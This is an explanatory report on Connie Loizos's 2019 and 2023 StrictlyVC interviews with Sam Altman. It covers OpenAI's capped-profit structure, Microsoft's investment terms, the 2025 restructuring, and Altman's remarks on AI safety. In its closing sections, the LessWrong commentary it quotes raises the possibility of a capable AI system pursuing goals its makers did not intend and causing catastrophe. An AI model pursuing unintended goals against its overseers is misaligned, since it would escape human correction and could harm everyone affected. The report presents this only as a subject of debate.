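# Connie Loizos's coverage of OpenAI's structure, funding and governance

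## Who Connie Loizos writes for, and how OpenAI was built

Connie Loizos is an American journalist who covers venture capital, the business of buying shares in young private companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. In 2013 she founded StrictlyVC, a newsletter for people in that business, which later added events and a podcast. She became editor-in-chief of the technology news site TechCrunch in 2023. She interviewed Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in front of StrictlyVC audiences in May 2019 and January 2023. She asked him about OpenAI's structure, money and safety, and others have since used his answers as evidence about the company. This report draws on her recorded interviews and works that cite her, and does not cover all her articles.

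### Her readers

Loizos writes in *About Connie* that she began covering the subject in 1996, when she joined the magazine *Red Herring*. She then covered venture capital for the *San Jose Mercury News*, moved to Thomson Reuters in 2007, and started StrictlyVC in late 2013. She became TechCrunch's Silicon Valley editor in 2015, according to MediaPost's *Yahoo Names Connie Loizos As EIC Of TechCrunch*, and continued to run StrictlyVC on the side. So during both Altman interviews she was a TechCrunch editor running an event under her own brand.

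Yahoo, then TechCrunch's owner, bought StrictlyVC in 2023 and made Loizos general manager of TechCrunch as well as its editor-in-chief. The private equity firm Regent bought TechCrunch from Yahoo in March 2025 (Waugh, 2025, *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage*). In June 2026, Loizos was still editor-in-chief and still co-hosting *StrictlyVC Download*, a podcast of interviews with people in technology, with Alex Gove, a former journalist and venture capitalist who by then ran StrictlyVC.

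According to StrictlyVC's *Mission*, the newsletter aims to be a free daily email solely about venture investing. It had 60,000 subscribers by August 2023 and made a profit from sponsors, according to Axios' *TechCrunch acquires StrictlyVC, appoints Connie Loizos to lead* (2023). Its events draw the same crowd of venture capitalists, founders, and executives who buy startups for larger companies. Investors also speak at the events and help put them on. In StrictlyVC's *May 14, 2018* (2018), Loizos thanked Lightspeed Venture Partners for supporting a drinks evening and Norwest Venture Partners for offering its San Francisco offices for her next event. Her closeness to investors is a reason to look hard at what she asked Altman, but it is not by itself evidence that she went easy on him.

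The same issue gives a fair idea of what these readers want to know. It has sections on companies that have just raised money, new venture funds, stock market listings and "exits", when investors turn their shares back into cash. The longest item is about an exit. Walmart was buying 77% of the Indian online retailer Flipkart for $16 billion, and Loizos focused on an unusual term that Reuters had reported first. After four years, investors holding 60% of the minority's shares could together force Flipkart to list on the stock market, at a valuation no lower than the one Walmart was paying. She read this as insurance for early investors who worried about giving up too much future gain by selling. Four days earlier she had written about the hedge fund Tiger Global, which had first invested in Flipkart in 2009, with $9 million, and was reportedly about to make some $3 billion from the same sale.

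### What a share normally buys

An investor reading items like these wants to know who controls a company, what a share entitles its owner to, and how the owner gets the money back. For most startups, the answers are fairly standard.

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law article by Weiss, describes how control of a startup usually shifts. At first the founders hold every board seat. Each venture firm that leads a large funding round then usually takes a seat, so founders and investors come to share control, and at a late stage the investors may hold the majority. Long before that, investors often have vetoes over big decisions. They want these rights because founders know much more than they do about whether the technology works, and because a founder in sole charge might use other people's money for personal benefit or make bad decisions with it.

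Someone who owns 5% of a company can expect about 5% of the price when somebody buys it. (Real contracts complicate this, but not by much when a company does very well.) An investor's return has no upper limit, which matters a great deal to venture funds because most startups return little and a fund depends on the rare one that returns a fortune. Investors get their money back when another company buys the startup, when the startup lists on the stock market, or when they sell their shares to someone else.

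OpenAI in 2019 departed from all of this.

### The board on top and the company below

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with $1 billion in promised donations. Its mission concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Within a few years, its leaders decided they needed billions of dollars more, mainly for computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then its chief scientist, said in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that it is much harder to find people willing to give money to a nonprofit because they never see any of it again.

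OpenAI (2019) announced its solution on March 11, 2019. The OpenAI nonprofit would control a new for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which employed around 100 people. "LP" stands for limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the proceeds without running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners.

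The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company. The company's primary legal duty was to advance the charter, OpenAI's published statement of principles, and returns for investors came second. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that order, even if they lost some or all of their stake, and OpenAI put the warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. OpenAI was willing, for example, to merge with another organisation that shared its values if the alternative was a race that neglected safety, and it told investors that such a merger might leave them with nothing.

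The rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a stake in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, including any decision to pay out money to investors or employees. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could have stakes. Three members worked for the company: Altman, Sutskever and the chairman, Greg Brockman. Sutskever told Stanford eCorner in 2023 that Altman had no equity but that the other founders did. If that was already so in 2019, Sutskever and Brockman could not have voted on such payouts.

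This nearly reverses the usual bargain for a venture investor. Khosla Ventures, the first venture capital firm to invest, had nobody on the board. The closest thing to an investor's representative was Reid Hoffman, a director whose charitable foundation had put money in. Vinod Khosla, the firm's founder, later called OpenAI "almost impossible to diligence", meaning that its governance was so odd that the usual checks before an investment hardly worked. He nevertheless made it the largest first investment of his 40-year career, by a factor of two, according to *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* (Mathews, 2023). He also admitted that his firm had invested without considering that the nonprofit's board, not Altman, oversaw the business. "I probably should have worried about it. But I didn't," he said, shortly after the board had dismissed Altman and Altman had won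 his job back.

Khosla underrated the board. Weiss thinks that admirers of such structures overrate boards, because directors can hold every formal right and still give way to whoever supplies the money, computing power or expertise if the alternative is to watch the company fail. These views are compatible, since a board can have the legal power to wipe out an investor's stake and still find that power very damaging to use.

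### The profit cap, worked through

The second departure was a limit on what a stake could earn. OpenAI called the new company a "capped-profit" company because each investor's total return was limited to a multiple of the sum invested, set at 100 times for the first round of investors. Anything above an investor's cap belonged to the OpenAI nonprofit. If OpenAI succeeded, its leaders expected this excess to be by far the larger part, with "orders of magnitude more value" created than the company would owe to its investors and staff.

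Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI and reportedly received 5% of the company, which implies a valuation of $1 billion. A cap of 100 times the investment limits the firm's return to $5 billion. If the stake stays at 5%, without being diluted by new shares issued to others, it reaches that limit when OpenAI is worth $100 billion.

| Value of the whole company | An ordinary 5% stake | The same stake with a cap of 100 times | Excess for the nonprofit |
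|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million | none |
| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | none |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | none |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $500 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |

Without dilution, an investor reaches the cap when the company's valuation has grown by the same multiple as the cap, here from $1 billion to $100 billion, regardless of the size of the stake. Dilution raises the valuation needed. If later funding rounds had halved Khosla Ventures' share to 2.5%, OpenAI would have had to reach $200 billion before the cap reduced the firm's return.

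Until a capped stake reaches its limit, it pays exactly what an ordinary one would, so the cap does little to restrain the pursuit of profit by investors far below it. An investor who has reached the limit has no financial reason to press for further growth, but one at a hundredth of it has nearly all the usual reasons. Weiss adds that a cap may even work against safety, because people with less to gain from a company's future value will be less willing to give up money for it now, and stricter safety standards cost money now. He also points out that large technology companies often invest to get early access to a technology, and a limit on returns does not reduce that motive. In 2019 the first-round cap was probably too far off to restrain investors or weaken safety much, but it did not stay far off for long. By December 2023, Mathews reported, Khosla Ventures' stake was worth billions of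 dollars at the price in a planned sale of existing shares.

Sutskever compared equity in OpenAI to a bond because the company owes its investors a finite amount and their claim ends once OpenAI has paid it. After the last such payment, he said, OpenAI would become a nonprofit again. The comparison is accurate about the cap on returns, but OpenAI did not promise its investors any return, whereas a bond issuer promises a fixed sum by a fixed date.

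The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected the multiple to fall as it made progress and the risk shrank. Microsoft invested $1 billion later in 2019, and Weiss cites a rumour that its cap was 20 times, which would have limited its return to $20 billion. A lower multiple need not mean a tighter limit. Someone who bought in at a valuation of $20 billion with a cap of 20 times would reach it only at $400 billion, four times the level at which Khosla Ventures would have reached its own. Working out how much OpenAI's success would bring the nonprofit therefore requires every investor's entry price and multiple. The broad design lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders'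 interests.

OpenAI had least to offer investors on the question of how they would get their money back. In March 2019 it was working only on new AI technology, not on commercial products. Its leaders wrote that they hoped to work out how to create a return only once they had built safe AGI. Khosla Ventures could calculate the maximum return on its $50 million, but it had no product, sales forecast or date from which to estimate when any money would arrive.

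## The May 2019 interview and its later use as evidence

Loizos asked Altman about investor returns in front of a StrictlyVC audience in May 2019. Her video of the conversation dates from May 18, a little over two months after OpenAI announced the capped-profit company and a little over two months before Microsoft first invested in it. Altman explained how OpenAI expected to make money for its investors, an answer people have mostly remembered as a joke. He also explained why OpenAI had limited how much they could make, and that explanation became evidence in a dispute over who should own OpenAI.

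### The "soft promise"

Altman said that OpenAI had made a "soft promise" to its investors that, once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. The wording comes from StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), in which Loizos read the answer back to him. She recalled that people had laughed and that Altman had conceded it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, the television comedy about startups, but had said "it is actually what I believe".

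The idea was less eccentric than it sounds. OpenAI had written much the same in March, and a system that outperforms people at most valuable work should also write better business plans than they do. Investors had no good way to judge whether or when OpenAI would build such a system. "Soft" was also accurate, since they had all signed paperwork accepting that they might get nothing.

### Microsoft's first billion

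OpenAI began looking for income before it had built AGI. On July 22, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. Brockman wrote that the most obvious way to cover OpenAI's costs was to build a product, but that this would change the company's focus. OpenAI planned instead to license some of the technology it developed on the way to AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to, and that licensing was meant to pay for the work on AGI. Fortune noted that some of the $1 billion might return to Microsoft as payment for computing.

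The deal was probably in preparation while Altman was on stage. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, asked their board to approve the investment, according to GeekWire, a technology news site. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead in AI and that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to catch up easily on its own. He also wanted a customer whose heavy demands on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would show what the company needed to build. Microsoft also obtained a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest a second billion, according to court documents that GeekWire examined. None of this depended on an AGI inventing a business model, so OpenAI's largest investor had little need for the soft promise.

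### Where the revenue came from

When Loizos read the promise back to Altman in January 2023, some weeks after ChatGPT launched, he replied that "in some sense that's what's happening". He said OpenAI had built an imperfect system that people could talk to, but had not known how to make money from it. It then released the system through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use a model, and outsiders found uses for it by playing around. He admitted that this was not quite the same as asking the system for a plan.

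That is a partial concession. Altman was right about the order of events, because OpenAI built a general technology first and found most of its customers later. But people, rather than an AGI, worked out what to sell. Altman told the same audience that OpenAI did not have an actual AGI, so the literal promise was not yet due. He answered "Not much" when Loizos suggested that OpenAI was at least making some revenue by licensing its models.

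By then Microsoft was pressing OpenAI to earn more. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's partnerships at the time, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Scott and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted OpenAI to reach it to justify a further investment of as much as $10 billion. In mid-January 2023, GeekWire found, Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would have a paid subscription. OpenAI introduced one on February 1, at $20 a month. Altman had just told Nadella that ChatGPT was at its capacity of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

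Subscriptions, licences and sales to businesses took OpenAI's revenue from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. On September 29, 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion and that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the total at $50 billion. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. The 2026 figures are annualized from the pace of sales at the time, so OpenAI did not necessarily take in $50 billion that year.

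OpenAI's returns to investors, like its revenue, came about in a fairly conventional way. Khosla Ventures' stake soared in value because others were willing to pay far more for a share of OpenAI than the firm had paid.

### The "light cone" and the case for a cap

In his answer about the profit cap, Altman said that if OpenAI succeeded, and if it tried, "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the ...". He said that was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

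The term "light cone" comes from physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places that light from it could reach in time. On a diagram with time running upward and space running across, this region widens into a cone. The light cone of all future value is therefore everything worth having that anyone starting from here and now could ever reach or make. Altman qualified his claim about it with "maybe".

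His argument starts from OpenAI's definition of AGI. The owner of systems that capable could sell their work and receive income that now goes to workers and other companies. The systems might also do research and create new industries. To collect all of this, one company would need a long lead, because rivals with equally good systems would drive prices down, and governments would have to leave its profits largely alone. Each of these conditions is open to doubt, but with so much at stake, even a small chance that they all hold is a reason to plan for that outcome.

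If OpenAI were one day worth $100 trillion, roughly the world economy's annual output, Khosla Ventures' original 5% would be worth $5 trillion without a cap and $5 billion with the cap of 100 times its investment. The cap would not reduce the firm's return in the outcomes that venture investors normally plan for, but it would send almost everything to the nonprofit in the outcome that worried Altman. An investor who thinks that outcome very unlikely would therefore give up little by accepting the cap.

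Hood doubted that the cap was much of a concession. Eight days before Microsoft announced its investment, she wrote to Nadella and others that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The rumoured limit of $20 billion on Microsoft's return would roughly fit her comparison. She and Altman could both be right, because a cap that high would matter enormously if OpenAI came to own a large part of the economy, but hardly at all if it became merely a very successful company.

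In her email, she also pointed out that the argument overlooked what Microsoft could earn by selling computing power, which the cap did not limit. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from its capped return as an investor.

A profit cap also doesn't determine who controls the technology. A person could have the power to decide whether an AGI is safe to release, who may use it and at what price, without receiving any profit. In 2019, OpenAI gave this role to the nonprofit's board. But GeekWire reported that certain "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners and any merger or dissolution, needed the approval of limited partners who had put in most of the capital. Microsoft had put in 85% of the capital, so it had an effective veto over these decisions.

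By the end of July, one investor could therefore block the kind of merger that OpenAI had said in March it was willing to make for safety's sake. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, later testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, according to GeekWire. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's leaders may not have asked for things they expected Microsoft to refuse.

### The letter to the attorneys general

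In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education, but would no longer control it. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter published that April, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Both could enforce OpenAI's obligations as a charity, because it was incorporated in Delaware and kept its charitable assets in California. The signatories included law professors, former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

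They placed Altman's "light cone" answer at the start of their section on what OpenAI means by AGI. They date the quotation to 2020 in the text, but their footnote cites Loizos's video of May 18, 2019, at 45 minutes and 34 seconds. The footnote must have the right year, since a 2019 video cannot contain a remark from 2020. The mistake is small, but the earlier date makes the remark more telling. By 2020, Microsoft was already OpenAI's dominant investor, whereas in May 2019 Altman was defending a new cap to an audience full of venture capitalists and telling them what investors like them should not be allowed to own.

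The signatories quoted Altman without comment, to show in his own words how much could be at stake before they turned to the law. If AGI might be worth anything like that much, profits above the cap could be worth more than every other asset the nonprofit had, and giving them to shareholders could be "a massive reallocation of wealth". The signatories therefore urged the attorneys general to demand OpenAI's internal estimates of what those profits might be. They also argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. They compared this to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

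The quotation also makes it harder for OpenAI to treat the cap as a technicality. In 2021, Altman told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI was nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit, where more is always better". In May 2023, he told Congress that the cap and nonprofit control were among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024.

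The remark, though, supports the cap much more directly than it supports nonprofit control, which was the signatories' main concern. For control, they relied on two firmer sources. OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to benefiting humanity rather than anyone's private gain, and a 1991 Delaware ruling holds that those who run such a charity have a special duty to advance its purpose. An attorney general can enforce that duty. The signatories argued that in a public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, and shareholders would usually want more profit.

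The signatories also drew on documents from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused it of betraying its charitable purpose. It is unclear whether any filing in the case cites the interview. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, the judge dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 after an advisory jury found that he had brought them too late. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

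### OpenAI's reasons for dropping the cap

OpenAI had given its main reasons before the letter appeared. In December, OpenAI (2024) argued that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. In a court filing on April 9, OpenAI (2025) added that every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares to investors and staff. Investors in its latest funding rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from some commitments, or let them reclaim their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

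The signatories replied that the board could already consider investors' interests when that served the mission. They accepted that competition might matter, but not that it justified giving up the safeguards that made OpenAI different from its competitors. Their best point was to ask why simplifying the shares required removing the nonprofit from control, since a company can change what its shares pay without changing who controls it.

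On May 5, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the planned public benefit corporation, the safeguard that mattered most to the signatories. It also announced that it would drop the profit cap, the safeguard Altman had defended to Loizos's audience. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. He also wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions.

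Altman's reply addresses the weakest assumption in the "light cone" argument, that one company would have a long lead. If several companies have similar systems, customers can switch, and no single group of investors is likely to collect everything. But if competition will hold profits down, a high cap costs investors nothing. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025. Someone who invested at that price, with returns capped at 10 times their investment, would not reach the cap until OpenAI was worth $3 trillion, even without dilution. An investor who insists on removing such a cap presumably sees some chance of exceeding it, which is the situation the cap was meant to cover.

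OpenAI's better argument was that the caps caused practical difficulties. Some of the earliest investors had probably reached their caps already, different investors had different limits, and newcomers could not easily compare a capped stake with a rival's ordinary shares. These are good reasons for a company that needs enormous sums to want simpler shares, but they do not address Altman's 2019 worry about what would happen if one company pulled far ahead.

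## The January 2023 interview on Microsoft, competition and safety

Loizos interviewed Altman again on January 12, 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at a StrictlyVC event on the 46th floor of Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes a standing-room crowd of investors, technology workers and journalists hoping for news of ChatGPT or OpenAI's next funding round. A speaker on an earlier panel told the crowd she knew they were "all waiting for Sam Altman".

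According to Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023), published three days before the event, Microsoft was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $29 billion. Microsoft (2023) announced a "multibillion dollar" investment on January 23, without giving the amount. So Loizos was questioning Altman in the middle of a deal that she knew he could not discuss.

### The terms of Microsoft's investment

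Microsoft had added $2 billion in 2021 to its first $1 billion, according to Quartz (2026), so the new deal brought its total to $13 billion. In return it got a claim on OpenAI's future profits. Kahn reported, from documents Fortune had seen, that OpenAI's earliest investors would get their money back first. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had earned $92 billion. Other investors and employees would take another 49%, up to about $150 billion, and Semafor had reported that the last 2% would go to the nonprofit.

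A return of $92 billion on $13 billion is about seven times the investment, far below the 100 times that OpenAI allowed its first investors. If the rumoured cap of 20 times on Microsoft's first $1 billion was right, the other $12 billion had a cap of six times.

In May 2026, one of Musk's lawyers questioned Nadella in court about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. GeekWire reported that, under a footnote in the memo, the $92 billion cap would grow by 20% a year from 2025. Four such increases would take it to $191 billion.

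*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports how David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, described the whole structure. OpenAI would have to pay out $275 billion before everyone reached their limit, and $6.08 billion of that, or about 2%, would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also receive everything above $275 billion. On those figures, ignoring the annual increases, it would receive about $2 billion if lifetime payouts reached $100 billion and about $731 billion if they reached $1 trillion.

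### Whether society was ready

Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* is an automatic transcript of the part of the conversation about OpenAI. Loizos began by asking why ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had surprised people so much. Altman said he did not know. Developers had been able to use ChatGPT's underlying model for about ten months, and he had expected one of them to build a chatbot with it.

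She then asked what had given him the confidence to release these systems, and whether there were enough guardrails. Altman said that OpenAI tried to break its own systems before release and brought in outside auditors, testers and safety organisations. He admitted that ChatGPT would cause real disruption, particularly in schools, but thought it better to start while the stakes were fairly low than to let the whole industry release something much stronger a few years later, when society would have no time to adjust. When she asked about the timing of GPT-4, he said only that OpenAI would release it when it was confident it could do so safely, and that in general it would hold technology back for much longer than people would like.

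Releasing AI in small steps works best if the company can tell how large each step is. Altman told the audience later that evening that he had expected about a tenth of the hype and users. An error of that size arguably supports his recommendation to start with weak systems, but it is also a reason to doubt that OpenAI would recognise a dangerous step in advance.

Kahn's reporting makes ChatGPT's release look less deliberate. Early testers did not take to the chatbot, so OpenAI tried building specialised ones, and it released the general one almost as a last resort. A former employee also told him that OpenAI had dropped its limits on access to DALL-E 2 as soon as two rivals released similar products. OpenAI replied that careful testing had made it confident in its safety systems. If the former employee was right, competition affected how gradually OpenAI released its products.

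### Competition and the profit cap

Loizos asked whether Google and many startups might turn OpenAI's product into a commodity. "To some degree I hope it is," Altman replied. He wanted several AGIs in the world, so that nobody became too powerful, and he wanted the price of machine intelligence to keep falling. When she objected that this was not great for business, he said OpenAI would be fine.

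Loizos returned to that remark a little later, pointing out that their previous conversation was just before the Microsoft deal. Altman said his confidence had nothing to do with Microsoft. He said the business would do well even if competition pushed down the price of each token, the small piece of text by which OpenAI charges. He added that because of its profit cap, OpenAI had no incentive to "capture all of the infinite dollars out there" and needed only to make enough for its "equity structure".

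This is a strange use for a profit cap, which doesn't help a company whose prices are falling. At most, the cap lets the company satisfy its investors sooner, because it owes them only a limited share of its profits. But under the terms then proposed, satisfying them would take about $275 billion, and a price war would have made that amount harder to reach. OpenAI's projected revenue for 2022 was just under $30 million and its projected loss was $544.5 million, according to Kahn.

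The cap came up again near the end. After an audience member asked about universal basic income, someone, probably Loizos, asked whether that was why OpenAI was a capped-profit company and whether it planned to give its proceeds back to society. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the next question comes from someone with teenagers and refers to a son's teacher whom Loizos had mentioned earlier. Altman was unsure whether the money would go to everyone as cash or pay for scientific research. He said AGI was different enough to need a custom structure and that "the cap will turn out to be super important".

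Altman's answers that evening are hard to reconcile with his argument in 2025 that the cap suited a world with one dominant company. In January 2023 he was already hoping for several AGIs, and he still thought the cap would matter a great deal. He did not flatly contradict himself, because hoping for competition is different from expecting it. He was less attached to the rest of the structure. Three weeks later he told Forbes that if OpenAI really got AGI "and it breaks", the company would need "something different", according to Bove (2023), in *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT*.

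### What the Microsoft agreement allowed

Loizos said she knew Altman was not keen on discussing deals, "so we won't", and asked how the partnership with Microsoft was going. Altman said Microsoft was the only technology company he would be excited to work with so closely. He said its leaders understood what AGI meant and why OpenAI needed "all the weirdness we do in our structure and our agreement with them".

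Loizos then asked about reports that Microsoft would put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Office software. Altman told her she knew he could not comment and asked why she had raised it. "I got to try," she said, but he would not discuss another company's product plans.

Her next question, which was narrower and worked better, was whether the pact with Microsoft stopped OpenAI from building its own software and services. Altman said no and pointed to ChatGPT. She asked whether OpenAI could have other partners too, and he said yes.

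The Decoder's *Microsoft not to get exclusive rights to OpenAIs models* credited Loizos and led with these two answers, but its headline claimed more than Altman had. Microsoft's announcement confirmed that each company could sell the technology independently, but kept Azure as the exclusive cloud provider for all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology. Altman's first answer was therefore accurate. His second was true of customers and many other kinds of partner, but omitted that a rival cloud company could not have had the same terms as Microsoft. GeekWire reported that the two companies ended both exclusive arrangements only in 2026.

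Besides its say in major decisions, Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 of its own full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees, though nobody mentioned this on stage. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property and not control of the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). His point is supported by the board's power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive without asking Microsoft, as it did in November 2023. Two days before the interview, Mathews and Kahn (2023) wrote in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* that control remained with the nonprofit's board. Some other coverage in early 2023 mistook Microsoft's large share of the profits for control.

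### Anthropic and common rules

Loizos then brought up Anthropic, a rival that a former OpenAI vice president of research had founded and that emphasized ethics to set itself apart. Altman interrupted to praise its people and say that several AGIs would be better than one. She asked whether all AI systems should follow a common code of principles, and whether governments should regulate this.

He thought society should set broad limits and let individual users choose within them, much as the law restricts some speech but lets people say things others find distasteful. Earlier he had imagined each user writing a few pages about their values for the AI to follow.

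This is a reasonable policy for what a chatbot may say. It is much less useful for deciding what a company must do before it releases a dangerous system, which was closer to the issue between OpenAI and Anthropic. Some former employees told Kahn that Anthropic's founders, many of whom had worked on safety, left partly because of OpenAI's turn towards commercial work. Loizos did not press the point, and next asked whether OpenAI would make a video generator.

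### "Lights out for all of us"

When Loizos opened the floor to questions, the first was about nuclear fusion. A second audience member then asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI. About a week later, Andy McKenzie posted an edited version of the exchange, *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* (2023), on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. He also attributed the question to the audience.

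Altman said the best case for AI was so good that describing it made a person sound crazy. He imagined AI making more discoveries in one year than humanity had made in 70,000 years. The bad case, which he thought was important to mention, was "like lights out for all of us".

He said he worried more in the short term about "an accidental misuse case", in which someone gets hold of a very powerful system. He did not think the AI would wake up and decide to be evil, and he said traditional AI safety thinkers revealed more about themselves than they meant to when they described what AGI would be like. Still, he said it was "impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work" and wanted much more of it. He complained that people treated capabilities work as bad and alignment work as good when the two were "almost the same thing". He said deep learning, the method behind systems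 like ChatGPT, was "just gonna solve all of these problems", and that progress in capabilities had so far also made systems safer.

Most of this was lost as the quotation spread. On January 25, Kahn printed it with a small change, as "the worst case is lights-out for all of us", and left out the remarks on misuse and alignment. The next day, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both* (Bove, 2023) used the quotation in its headline and described Altman as calling the future a toss-up, although he had given no odds.

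LessWrong readers had the longer answer, and they argued about the parts that Fortune left out. One commenter on McKenzie's post accused Altman of "inventing a guy to be mad at", since few people who study the problem expect a machine to turn evil. They fear that a capable system will pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Another commenter found some of the community's talk silly too, and put the chance that alignment worries were totally overblown at perhaps 50%. But this commenter thought Altman had misdescribed the concern and dismissed it with a remark about other people's psychology.

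The same commenter agreed that misuse would do more harm in the short term, but warned that this period might be quite short. The two dangers can also overlap. If someone steals a model and runs it recklessly, OpenAI might call that misuse, but it becomes a catastrophe for humanity only if the model itself behaves badly.

One possible reading of Altman's claim about capabilities and alignment is that research on one often helps the other, and there is good evidence for that. OpenAI had found it hard to get GPT-3 to produce what users wanted, and training with human feedback made its successors more useful and easier to steer. Researchers also cannot fully study how powerful systems fail until they have some.

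But he may have meant that making systems more capable will by itself make them safe, which does not follow. A weak system could not kill everyone, however badly it was aligned. As another commenter argued, what matters is how safe a system is by the time it can kill everyone, and reaching that point sooner leaves less time to prepare.

Nate Soares made a similar objection to Altman directly. At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI to end in disaster on its present course. Altman had sent him a draft essay that called the division between safety and capabilities a false dichotomy. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023), Soares accepted that the two were often connected but argued that capabilities were far ahead. He thought that even if capabilities work stopped at once, alignment research would need many years to catch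 up. Altman kept the phrase, but the published essay had a new sentence about the importance of raising the ratio of safety progress to capability progress, which conceded that people could tell the two apart.

In the essay, Altman also gave a better reason for the profit cap than the one Loizos had heard. Without a cap on returns, he wrote, OpenAI might have an incentive to pursue value without limit and release something catastrophically dangerous. Soares approved of that part of the essay.

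It would be unfair to hold Altman too tightly to an unprepared answer, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out. Later in the same session, when somebody asked how AI safety compared with safety in fields like self-driving cars, he said that AGI was "really different" because the stakes were so high and irreversible situations so easy to imagine, and that it needed new safety processes and standards. This answer was more careful than his earlier one, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning will simply solve the problem.

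### How well Loizos questioned him

Loizos's best questions were those Altman could answer yes or no. When she asked about Microsoft's rights, specifically whether the pact barred OpenAI from building its own products, he made a claim that anyone could check eleven days later. When she asked how the partnership was going, he offered compliments. She had also promised in advance not to discuss the deal, which was the subject her audience most wanted to hear about from him.

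Loizos asked several questions about governance, including guardrails, common rules for AI companies and, probably, the purpose of the cap. She did not ask who could remove Altman, although the facts were available from Mathews and Kahn, who had just described the board's control and named directors. But few people were thinking about the board's power to remove him at the time, and even Khosla had overlooked it.

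Loizos also didn't ask how large the later caps were. Semafor had reported that they varied between groups of investors, but the dollar figures were not yet public. Altman may well have refused to answer, as he had about Bing. He might still have answered a more general question, such as how much OpenAI would have to earn before most of its profits went to the nonprofit.

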